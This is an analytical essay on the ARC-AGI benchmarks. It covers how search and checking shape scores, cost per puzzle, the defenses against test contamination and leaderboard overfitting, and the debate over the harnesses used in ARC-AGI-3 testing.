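Unlike the skeptic, Case and Danger think AlexNot shows that symbolic search can have some fluid intelligence, and they used a version of it to rediscover known differential equations from sparse, noisy data. ironbar, who entered the 2025 competition, makes a similar argument from how people solve problems. When people fail, they learn from the failure, avoid repeating it and try something else, in a cycle that may take seconds for a puzzle and years for a research project. ARC Prize goes further and writes that "refinement is intelligence".

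That slogan is too strong, because the 2020 winner also proposed and checked solutions, and few people would call it intelligent. Good solvers differ from bad ones mostly in the quality of their proposals. A blind search through sequences of eight operations would take tens of thousands of years, yet the 2026 entrants had three minutes per puzzle, so they must have been trying promising rules almost from the start. These systems still needed insight, in the sense of a good idea of which rules are worth trying, and search made up for that idea being unreliable.

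But this leaves open where the good proposals came from. A model may propose the right rule because it is good at analyzing unfamiliar grids, or because it practiced on thousands of puzzles with similar rules. Search can also provide practice. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, searches for programs and then trains its language model on the records of its own searches. Chollet and colleagues report that this improved the model's results on ARC-AGI-1. After such training, the model may need only a few candidates to find a rule that took hundreds in the previous round.

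The skeptic's argument about checking is stronger. ARC-AGI puzzles come with two to five solved examples, and a computer can test a proposed rule against all of them in a fraction of a second. Few problems outside programming and mathematics can be checked as quickly and exactly. A doctor, for example, can't try a thousand treatments on a patient and keep the one that works. A score that depends heavily on checking is therefore evidence of reasoning ability mainly for problems that can be checked this way.

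Developers could show how much a system's score depends on repeated attempts by publishing its score at several numbers of attempts per puzzle, including one. Readers could then see whether a model that scores 90% usually finds the rule on the first try or needs 500 tries. The two results for the o3 preview partly do this, but even the lower score came from six samples per puzzle.

### Cost per puzzle

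Developers can raise their scores by spending more on computing, so ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per puzzle. ARC Prize explains, "True intelligence isn't just about solving problems, but solving them efficiently". Showing cost alongside score follows Chollet's definition in spirit, and it prevents a company from presenting a very expensive result as if it described an ordinary product.

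| Date | Version | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | About $20,000 |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $200 |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Berman's second system | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Released o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |
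| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, public set | AlexNot | 13.33% | $0.000035 |

Within a year, the cost of scoring above 75% on ARC-AGI-1 fell from $200 to $8.42. The drop on ARC-AGI-2 was larger. Chen's program ran under the same limits as NVARC, so it probably also cost around 20 cents per puzzle. That is less than 1% of what Poetiq's software had cost a year before, and Chen's program scored 37 points higher. Twenty cents is also much less than the $5 bonus human testers earned for each puzzle they solved.

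The argument that machines match people on these puzzles only by using enormous amounts of computing was reasonable in 2024 and 2025, but it no longer holds for ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025, ARC Prize wrote that reaching the 85% target was mainly an engineering problem, while closing the efficiency gap would take science and new ideas. One year later, four teams had passed 85% within the competition's efficiency limits. They may have had new ideas, but Frieder's account of an 87% entry reads much more like a long list of good engineering.

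A low cost per puzzle doesn't show that a system is efficient in Chollet's sense, though. His formula counts experience and prior knowledge, and the cost of running the test includes neither. Suppose a developer spends $1 million training a model that then solves each puzzle for 20 cents. Spread over the 120 fully private puzzles, the training adds more than $8,000 to the cost of each. Moving the expensive reasoning into the preparation of training data, as NVARC's developers did, lowers the measured cost per puzzle without making the system a more efficient learner.

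Most systems' reported costs leave out training, but the 67 cents reported for mvakde's transformer includes it. AlexNot needed no training, although people had to write its pattern detectors. Both systems are cheap however their costs are counted, but they score far below the systems that began with a large language model. Dollar costs have fallen so quickly that they no longer count against the leading systems, but the amount of training those systems need before the test still does.

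## How designers keep the test puzzles unseen

A developer can prepare a system for ARC-AGI by obtaining the test puzzles (test-data contamination) or by training it on similar ones (task contamination). Most of the foundation's defenses guard against test-data contamination and do little about task contamination. ARC-AGI-3 is the first version the foundation designed specifically to counter task contamination.

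### Hidden puzzles and public scores

The simplest defense is to keep the test puzzles secret and disregard scores on the public ones. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation promises never to list a public-set score on its official leaderboard. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying human moves, so even a perfect public score can mean little. Developers can still post public scores on the foundation's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where they report most results themselves and the foundation rarely checks them.

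Public scores can mislead even when nobody replays moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that they ran one model on every game, ran a second model on any game where the first scored below 80, and kept the higher score. Developers can do this as often as they like with public games, but the foundation counts only one run on the hidden puzzles.

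Scores can also fall steeply on hidden games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that one agent scored 72.5 on the public games and 16.53 on the hidden ones. The two scores use somewhat different measures and the games differ in difficulty, so overfitting can't explain the whole gap. But according to ARC Prize's post on its first milestone prize, one prizewinner in the 2026 competition also found that tests on the public games were a poor guide to leaderboard results.

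The foundation uses public scores to check for overfitting. In 2024 it treated a result as overfit if the public and semi-private scores differed by more than 10 percentage points. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists a system by Akyürek and colleagues that exceeded this limit, scoring 62.8% on the public puzzles and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, a gap of 15.3 points. Ryan Greenblatt's system was within the limit, with scores of 42% and 43%.

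ARC Prize's current testing policy limits the gap between a system's scores on two sets of puzzles to 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit is too strict for sets of 120 puzzles. If the two sets behave like random samples from one pool, a system that solves half the puzzles without cheating would exceed the limit by chance nearly two-thirds of the time. Land's solver has a gap of 3.2 points, just over the 3-point limit.

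The foundation also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private puzzles have leaked. This signal is weak for strong models, because a model that solves 96% of the semi-private puzzles can score at most 4 points higher on the public ones, whether or not anything has leaked. Practice on similar puzzles could also raise both scores without changing the gap.

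For ARC-AGI-3, it isn't clear whether models should score higher on the public games or the hidden ones. A higher public score is normal if the public games are easier, but suspicious if they are harder. The foundation called the public games materially easier than the hidden ones in its April 2026 paper, but later called them harder than the semi-private set in its testing policy. Zeng and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. These scores fit the paper, but one weak result can't settle the matter.

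### Puzzles that pass through companies' servers

To test a commercial model, the foundation has to send the puzzles to the company that runs it. It doesn't send the answers, but this offers little protection, because anyone at the company who kept the puzzles could easily solve them by hand and add them to the training data.

ARC Prize requires every company whose models it tests to agree to zero data retention, meaning the company may not store the puzzles. It also keeps web search off during tests, because a search query could leak part of a puzzle onto the internet. If ARC Prize finds that a company has targeted its test sets, it can remove the results, announce the removal, and ban the company from future tests.

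The foundation has to trust companies to follow these rules because it can't inspect their servers. It would probably learn of a breach only from an insider or a suspicious score. It plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, partly because more puzzles may leak over time.

The foundation has enforced the retention rule even when that meant leaving out a leading model. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts sent to Claude Fable 5 for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests under that policy. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Fable 5 still had no published ARC-AGI-3 score to compare with it.

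Constellation Research reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* that Anthropic later offered customers an option as private as zero retention. The official table now includes Claude Fable 5.2, so the two sides presumably agreed on terms.

As a further safeguard, the testing policy requires that a company selling access to its model earn more than $10 million a month from it. The theory is that paying customers push companies to build models that work well in general. But these companies also advertise their ARC-AGI scores, which gives them a reason to train for the test.

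The foundation doesn't strictly follow every part of the policy. The policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 list runs that cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

Some of the foundation's donors are AI companies. Its policy is to give them no access to hidden puzzles and no say over what the foundation tests or when it publishes. An outside panel of three academics reviews the methods but not each result.

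### Offline competitions

In the yearly competition, entrants' programs run offline and can't send the puzzles anywhere, so the designers don't have to trust a company's servers. Nguyen and Trinh explain that, for ARC-AGI-2, one run covers both the 120 semi-private puzzles and the 120 fully private ones. During the competition, entrants see only their semi-private score.

ARC Prize's 2025 rules also required entrants to share their solutions before seeing their final scores. In 2024, MindsAI could see that it had the top score before deciding not to publish its code. Publication lets other researchers rerun a winning program and check how it works, though it doesn't keep the puzzles secret.

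Offline scoring protects best against leaks, but it excludes the leading commercial models and doesn't limit what entrants do beforehand. NVARC's system, for example, ran offline after training on 3.2 million puzzles, and it could benefit from that training without seeing a hidden puzzle in advance.

### What repeated scores reveal

Even an offline test reveals some information, because entrants see their scores. ARC-AGI-1 had only 100 private puzzles, and all four competitions from 2020 to 2024 used the same ones. Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them.

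Suppose a team adds a hole-counting operation to its program and its score rises from 30 to 32. The team can infer that about two of the hidden puzzles it had been missing probably involve holes, and spend more time on similar rules. A team could also probe the set deliberately by submitting a program that skips every puzzle with a grid wider than 20 cells. The drop in its score would show how many of the puzzles it normally solves have grids that wide. Each score reveals very little, but many teams can use thousands of scores to fit their programs to the same 100 puzzles.

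Repeated scoring also rewards luck. Suppose a team submits 100 versions of a program to a test of 100 puzzles, and each version would solve 30% of such puzzles on average. Chance typically moves a score by about 4.6 points, so if each version's luck were independent, the best would score about 41%. Actual versions share most of their code and tend to be lucky on the same puzzles, so the effect is smaller.

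Chollet and colleagues proposed using one hidden set for scores during the competition and another for the final ranking. ARC-AGI-2 adopted this design. A team can still tune its program to the first, semi-private set, but this raises its final score only if the changes also work on the final set, on which it got no feedback. The proposal's claim that a second set "eliminates the risk" is slightly too strong if organizers reuse the final set for several years, since each year's final scores also reveal something about the puzzles.

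Tuning to the private puzzles could have inflated ARC-AGI-1 scores. The semi-private set, which the foundation added in 2024, offers a check because the competition programs had received no feedback on it. Programs closely tuned to the older private puzzles should do much worse on the newer ones. The 2020 winner scored about 20% on the private set and 17% on the semi-private set. The ARChitects, the 2024 winners, scored 53.5% and 56%. With 100 puzzles in each set, chance alone could easily produce differences of this size, so these two programs show no sign of a large effect from tuning.

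### Leaderboard and final scores in 2025 and 2026

A team that has overfitted to the semi-private puzzles should drop when its final score comes out. All four of the 2025 teams below scored lower on the fully private set:

| Team | Leaderboard score | Final private score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% | −3.6 points |
| The ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% | −0.4 points |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | −2.8 points |
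| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | −5.4 points |

The final scores come from Chollet and colleagues. The leaderboard scores for the last three teams come from ARC Prize's 2025 standings, apparently from partway through the competition. The ARChitects reached 16.94% in August with a model they later replaced, so their row compares scores from two different systems. Because a leaderboard shows each team's best score so far, which can only rise, the real gap between a team's best leaderboard score and its final score was at least as large as the table shows.

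NVARC's score is easy to misreport. NVIDIA described 24.03% as the team's score on the public leaderboard, although it is the final private score.

The drops were modest in points, though Barbadillo lost nearly half of his score. With 120 puzzles in each set, chance could explain each drop. The fact that all four teams dropped adds little evidence of overfitting, because they all faced the same two sets. If the private puzzles were slightly harder for AI systems, every team would have dropped without any overfitting. The most likely explanation is a mixture of lucky leaderboard scores and some tuning.

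Faisal reports the 2026 winners' final scores but not their leaderboard scores, so the two can't be fully compared. Chen's program had a final score of 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, and leaderboard scores can't exceed 100%, so it dropped by at most 8.75 points. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with a final score of 72.56%. Frieder's 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 shouldn't be compared with that score because it comes from the leaderboard.

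The separate final set mattered more in 2026 because teams submitted far more entries, which gave them many more chances to tune their programs or get lucky. Faisal counts 98,208 entries across the two 2026 competitions, compared with 15,154 in the single 2025 competition. But the winning final score on ARC-AGI-2 rose by 67 points in a year, while the 2025 drops suggest that overfitting to the leaderboard adds only a few.

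### How ARC-AGI-3 made the hidden games different

None of these defenses stops a developer from training on millions of puzzles that resemble the hidden ones. This training prepared systems well for ARC-AGI-2 because the foundation had deliberately made its public and hidden evaluation sets similar.

ARC-AGI-3 gives developers much less to imitate:

| | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 1,120 puzzles | 25 games |
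| Semi-private | 120 puzzles | 55 games |
| Fully private | 120 puzzles | 55 games |
| Hidden items compared with public ones | Matched in difficulty for people | Deliberately different in kind |

The public games mainly show the format. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the hidden games use a wider range of mechanics, have limited overlap with the public games, and combine mechanics in deeper ways. Mechanics are the rules of a game, such as what happens when two objects collide. Training a model on a million variations of the public games should therefore cover only part of what the hidden games require.

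Making the hidden games both harder than the public ones and different from them makes a low score more difficult to explain. A system that does well on the public games and badly on the hidden ones may have overfitted, or the hidden games may simply have been harder. Outsiders also can't check how different the hidden games are without seeing them.

The designers tried to keep the games different from one another too. In their novelty check, they asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. If so, they considered the games too similar. In symbols, where L is the length of a program, two games A and B fail if:

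L(A and B together) ≤ ½ × (L(A) + L(B))

The idea resembles Chollet's use of program length to measure how much new information a task requires. Two games that need the same solution add little to the test, because a system that has worked out one has nearly worked out the other. Some invented examples show how strict the check is:

| Relationship between the games | Program for A | Program for B | Program for both | Saving | Result |
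|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rules, different appearance | 200 lines | 200 lines | 200 lines | 50% | Too similar |
| 120 lines of each solution are shared | 200 lines | 200 lines | 280 lines | 30% | Passes |
| A is a simple version of B | 100 lines | 300 lines | 300 lines | 25% | Passes |

The check catches games that are nearly the same, but two games can share more than half of their solution and still pass. A short game can pass even if it is entirely contained in a longer one, because a program that solves both can't be much shorter than the program for the harder game.

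Comparing games in pairs also can't show whether the whole collection reuses a small set of mechanics. If 110 games used different combinations of the same 30 rules, most pairs might pass, but a model that had practiced all 30 rules would still have a large advantage. The check helps remove duplicates, but the protection against task contamination comes mainly from giving the hidden games mechanics that the public ones lack.

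A developer can get around that protection by generating practice games that go beyond the public ones. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a related benchmark, shows that this has become practical. It used AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 to write 28 candidate games for its test with ARC Prize's own game engine. Each game had its own mechanics and a program to solve it, and the agents designed each one to differ from the 25 public games. An AI company could use the same method to produce training data.

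Such games might not match the hidden ones, and several of the 28 were versions of well-known puzzles. But every ARC-AGI-3 game uses a 64-by-64 grid, 16 colors and a handful of controls, and relies on Core Knowledge. A developer with enough computing power could generate games across much of that range without knowing which games the foundation chose.

The foundation calls this kind of preparation domain-specific overfitting. It says its official leaderboard will focus on systems without special preparation for ARC-AGI-3, and it bars specialized harnesses from it. The foundation can control the software it uses to run a test but can't see what a company put in its training data, so for commercial models this part of the defense also depends on trust.

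### Defenses used by other benchmarks

Other benchmarks face the same problem, and many publish their test questions. Some include a marker, a long random string of characters, in every file so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. If a model can reproduce the marker, it was probably trained on the benchmark's files. The method fails when someone copies a question without its marker or when a developer doesn't filter the data.

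Developers also search training data for passages that overlap with test questions. These searches find exact copies but can miss a paraphrase or a translation. An ARC-AGI grid puzzle, for example, can appear in eight orientations, and its ten colors can be reassigned in about 3.6 million ways, which gives up to 29 million versions with the same underlying rule. A search for the original grid would miss nearly all of them. A better search could convert every grid to a standard orientation and coloring first, but it would still miss a new puzzle that used the same rule on different shapes.

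Another approach is to rewrite the questions and see whether scores fall, as Beger and colleagues did when they replaced ARC-AGI's digits with symbols. This can show that a model relies on the exact form of a question, but it is much less useful for detecting whether the model has practiced on the same kind of problem.

*Continual-ARC* compares how much a system learns from a public series of tasks and from a private set. If the system learns a smaller share of the private set, by more than the statistical uncertainty in both figures, *Continual-ARC* treats this as a sign that someone tuned the system to the public tasks. This could catch a system built around the public series, but not broad practice that helped equally with both.

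Most of these methods protect particular test items, and few make practice on similar ones less useful:

| Defense | Against leaked test items | Against practice on similar items |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test set | Strong while it stays secret | None |
| Zero-data-retention agreement | Depends on trust | None |
| Offline scoring | Strong | None |
| Separate set for final scores | Strong against tuning to the leaderboard | None |
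| No official public-set scores | Strong for public items | None |
| Hidden games unlike the public ones | Slight | Partial |
| Novelty check | None | Slight |
| Marker strings | Partial | None |
| Overlap searches | Catch close copies | Slight |
| Rewritten items | Partial | Slight |
| New items in the same format | Strong at first | Slight |
| New format | Strong at first | Strong at first |

Replacing the questions regularly is a good defense against leaks, since a model can't have trained on questions written after its training. It helps against practice only if the new questions also require something new. A fresh set of ordinary grid puzzles would do little to challenge a model that had practiced on millions of them, so changing the format in ARC-AGI-3 was a stronger defense than adding more grid puzzles would have been.

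A new format may not stay unfamiliar for long. Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games in March 2026, and ARC Prize reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The models may have become better at exploring and planning, so the rise doesn't show that the defenses failed. But it took only six months, half of ARC Prize's planned interval between versions. Faisal reports that ARC Prize hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

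## ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is the designers' main response to the objection that systems can train on similar puzzles. It uses games whose controls, rules and goals a model has to discover for itself, so practice on millions of grid puzzles should help little. This seemed to work for more than three months after the release in March 2026, when the top score stayed under 8%. The top score then rose to nearly 100% in less than two months, partly because the testers changed the software around the models.

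### A game from the player's side

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The possible controls are five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell, and each game uses some or all of them. There are no instructions, and the designers avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Nothing changes until the player makes a move, so quick reflexes don't help.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one of the public games, FT09. The grid contains small patterned tiles, and each pattern specifies which neighboring tiles must match a reference color and which must differ. A new player doesn't know this and has to try the controls, watch what changes, and eventually guess that the patterns are instructions. As in the puzzle about holes, the important step is to see that some shapes stand for something else. But a static puzzle comes with solved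 examples, while a player in a game has to gather evidence by acting, and every experiment uses a move.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that a player can sometimes finish by luck. In one game, random play wins it once in 355 tries. Later levels combine what players learn in the earlier ones, so a player who got through by luck soon gets stuck.

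The designers counted moves as well as wins for a practical reason. In a preview competition they held in summer 2025 with three hidden games, the top two programs both tried as many moves as they could in the hope of stumbling on a winning combination. The better one had learned to predict which moves would change the picture, which falls short of understanding a game, and it scored 12.58%.

### How the score works

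The foundation calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. If people needed h moves to finish a level when they first met it, and the system needs a moves, then:

level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. If a game has n levels and the system finishes the first k of them, the game score is the smaller of these two numbers:

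- (1 + 2 + … + k) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)
- (1 × score on level 1 + 2 × score on level 2 + … + k × score on level k) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

The final score is the average over all the games. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which would allow a score of up to 132% on a level. However, the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%, and the formula in *Schema* (2026) matches the text.

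If people finish a level in 10 moves and a system takes 100, its efficiency is 10 ÷ 100, or 0.1. Squaring that gives 0.01, so the system scores 1% for the level. Squaring penalizes extra moves heavily. A system that needs twice as many moves as people do gets 25% instead of 50%. The cap limits the benefit of a lucky exploit, such as finishing a 20-move level in two moves.

These invented results for a six-level game show how the parts fit together:

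| What the system does | Game score |
|---|---|
| Finishes all six levels at the human pace | 100% |
| The same, but takes twice as many moves on level 6 | 79% |
| Finishes levels 1 to 5 at the human pace and fails level 6 | 71% |
| Finishes levels 1 to 5 in half the human moves and fails level 6 | 71% |
| Finishes levels 1 to 4 at the human pace | 48% |
| Finishes only the tutorial, at the human pace | 5% |

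To save money, the foundation ends an official run once a system has used five times the human number of moves on a level. The system in the 100-move example would therefore stop at 50 moves and score nothing. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible because a level finished that slowly earns at most 4%. That is true for the slow level, but a system that struggles on level 2 and would have caught on afterward loses the chance to score on levels 3 to 6.

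RHAE counts only moves made in the game itself. A system can think for an hour between moves, or write a program that simulates the game and try thousands of moves in it, without lowering its score. RHAE therefore measures how much experience of the game a system needs, but not how much computation.

### The human baseline

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who finished it, so those who got stuck don't affect it.

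ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarized the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." Four months later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

The two human figures are compatible. The 100% means that every game was finished by at least one person, as it did for ARC-AGI-2, while the 48% estimates what one person would get under the rules used to score models. A tester who finishes four levels out of six at the baseline pace and then gives up would score 48%. Even if everyone finished, the average would fall short of 100%, because slower finishers on each level lose credit and faster ones can gain very little. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the formula alone gives reason to expect a number well below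 100%.

The models at launch scored far below even 48%. A model that finished only the tutorials, at the human pace, would have scored around 4% or 5%. The launch models scored less than that, so they could not reliably finish even the tutorials at that pace.

### Scores with the standard software

A harness is the software around a model that decides what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it has. The foundation's standard harness is deliberately bare. It shows the model the grid, asks for a move and carries the model's written reply over to the next turn, so any notes in the reply survive. These are semi-private scores with that harness:

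| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The December figures are from Faisal. The Opus 5 score is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and may be a little low, because the foundation was short of time and tested the model only at high reasoning effort, not at the maximum.

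The test conditions also changed slightly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a rewording of the standard prompt that adds an explicit invitation for the model to write down context for its next turn. The original prompt mentioned only that the reply would carry over. This change might matter a lot because the model's notes are its main form of memory in the test, but it can hardly explain a rise from 1.5% to 81.2%.

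The new format met one of its designers' goals, because whatever had made some models good at grid puzzles did not carry over to the games by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games in the same month that GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. In November, according to ARC Prize, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Two kinds of overfitting

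The foundation had expected developers to target the games, and *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways of doing so. In task-specific overfitting, developers train a model on the public games or design a harness for them, then report a score on those same games. In domain-specific overfitting, they prepare a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on similar games or by putting strategies for such games into the harness. Such a system could do well even on hidden games, but part of the intelligence behind its score would belong to its developers. This is the old objection to Evans's ANALOGY program, applied to the software around a language model.

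The foundation's evidence against harnesses comes from an experiment it ran before launch. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, built at Duke University, lets the model run Python code to search through its own past moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On the game BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

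*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and work the controls, which the 97.1% score establishes. It also concludes that a harness's success on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. The example supports this second conclusion less well than the paper suggests. TR87 is not among the three games the builders worked with, so unless they had met it in some other form, the harness's success carried over to one unfamiliar game but not to another.

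Outside developers soon built harnesses that did well on the public games. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), the model writes the game's rules as a Python program, checks the program against every move so far, and uses it to plan before making real moves. GPT-5.5 averaged 58.12% on the public games this way, while it scored 0.4% on the semi-private games with the standard harness. In *Memento 3* (2026), Claude Opus 5 used a similar approach and finished all 25 public games in 7,518 moves, compared with a human baseline of 17,135.

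Scores like these can be criticized as task-specific overfitting, and the foundation warns against reading them as progress toward AGI. But a harness can score well without being built for the benchmark. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score, presumably on the public games, using the company's ordinary software kit for building AI agents.

### OpenAI's objection

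In July 2026, OpenAI complained that the standard harness was not neutral. Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed*, could hardly play simple puzzle games. ARC Prize had already looked for the causes of such failures in May. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote out a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. OpenAI similarly examined Sol's attempts and blamed two features of the harness.

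After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most about 42 pictures. In a long game, the early experiments that revealed the rules would be dropped from the record.

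OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, has the model summarize the record when it gets too long, instead of losing its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

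The result undermined the foundation's comparison between companies more than its view of AI in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether the foundation had used an older OpenAI-style connection that lacked features already available through Anthropic's. If so, OpenAI's models were at a disadvantage. But the claim in the article's title doesn't follow from the scores, because Sol's 38.3% is from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% is from the semi-private ones. Sol's standard score had been nearly half lower on the semi-private games than on the public ones.

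Chollet accepted much of the objection. He said that general settings any customer can switch on were fair, even if they differ between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". He told OpenAI that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Astra's best score with the standard harness was 62.7%. With a "provider adapter", which retains reasoning and uses compaction, it scored 99.9%. The adapter run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the standard run. On the games Astra solved under both conditions, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

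In the standard results, Astra unexpectedly did better with its reasoning switched off than at low effort, which supports OpenAI's diagnosis. A likely explanation is that a model with no private reasoning writes out its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. Nobody seems to have tested this, and with one run per setting, some of the difference may be luck.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* complains that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. That criticism is fair, and TNW admits having made the same mistake. The article's title goes too far, though, as a comparison of the two models under both conditions shows:

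| Model | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% semi-private, 13.3% public | 38.3% public |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% semi-private | 99.9% semi-private |

Changing the software added 25 points to Sol's score and 37 to Astra's. Switching from Sol to Astra added 55 points with the standard harness and about 62 with the better memory, though the last figure is rough because it compares different sets of games. Even so, the new model accounts for more of the rise than the new software, and Sol still scored far below a perfect score with the same settings.

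The foundation now reports both conditions, which ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says "answer different evaluation questions". The choice affects the ranking of companies as well as the size of the scores:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The official results table lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but this must be the adapter score, since Faisal reports 81.2% for the standard harness. Fable leads Gemini by 31 points with the standard harness, but the two score almost the same with adapters.

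### Which system is under test?

The foundation's best argument for the standard harness is that a generally intelligent system ought to manage without help. The model can read in the prompt that its reply will carry over, so a capable one should write down what it has learned, as a person with a failing memory and a notebook would. The shared interface also means that a difference between two scores reflects the models, not their engineers' software. If each company uses its own harness, scores are harder to compare, and a company could quietly add features that happen to suit the games.

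OpenAI's best argument is that the standard harness deletes the model's reasoning after each move, while every human tester could remember why they made their last one. Sol was trained with its reasoning retained and ordinarily runs that way, so the standard harness tested it in a condition its customers rarely encounter. The adapter retains the model's reasoning between moves and contains no information about keys, tiles or mazes.

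OpenAI has the better case if the goal is to test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The standard harness makes the model forget its reasoning after every move, which is a strange condition for a test of learning, and the people who set the human baseline didn't face it. The harness is still useful for the narrower purpose of testing how well a model decides what to write down. That skill matters in long projects, where the full record of past work doesn't fit in the model's context.

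This doesn't justify every harness. Letting a model keep its thoughts is different from telling it to look for a key and a door, and Chollet's rule puts the boundary in a sensible place. Tools fall between the two. The foundation also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model execute code. In a maze-like game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to navigate, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. Nobody had told it to build these particular tools, but the human testers had no code interpreter, and the foundation treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

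### Astra's moves and notes

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people do. It had thought that AI systems might learn to finish games but would need much more exploration than people.

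The comparison may favor Astra slightly. The foundation paid its testers $5 for each game they finished, regardless of how many moves they made, and an extra click takes a person almost no effort. Some testers did restart levels to improve their efficiency, but many people probably tried moves out where a model would have reasoned first. If each move had cost the testers money, the baseline would likely have been lower, but it would have to be much lower to overturn the result on 96% of levels.

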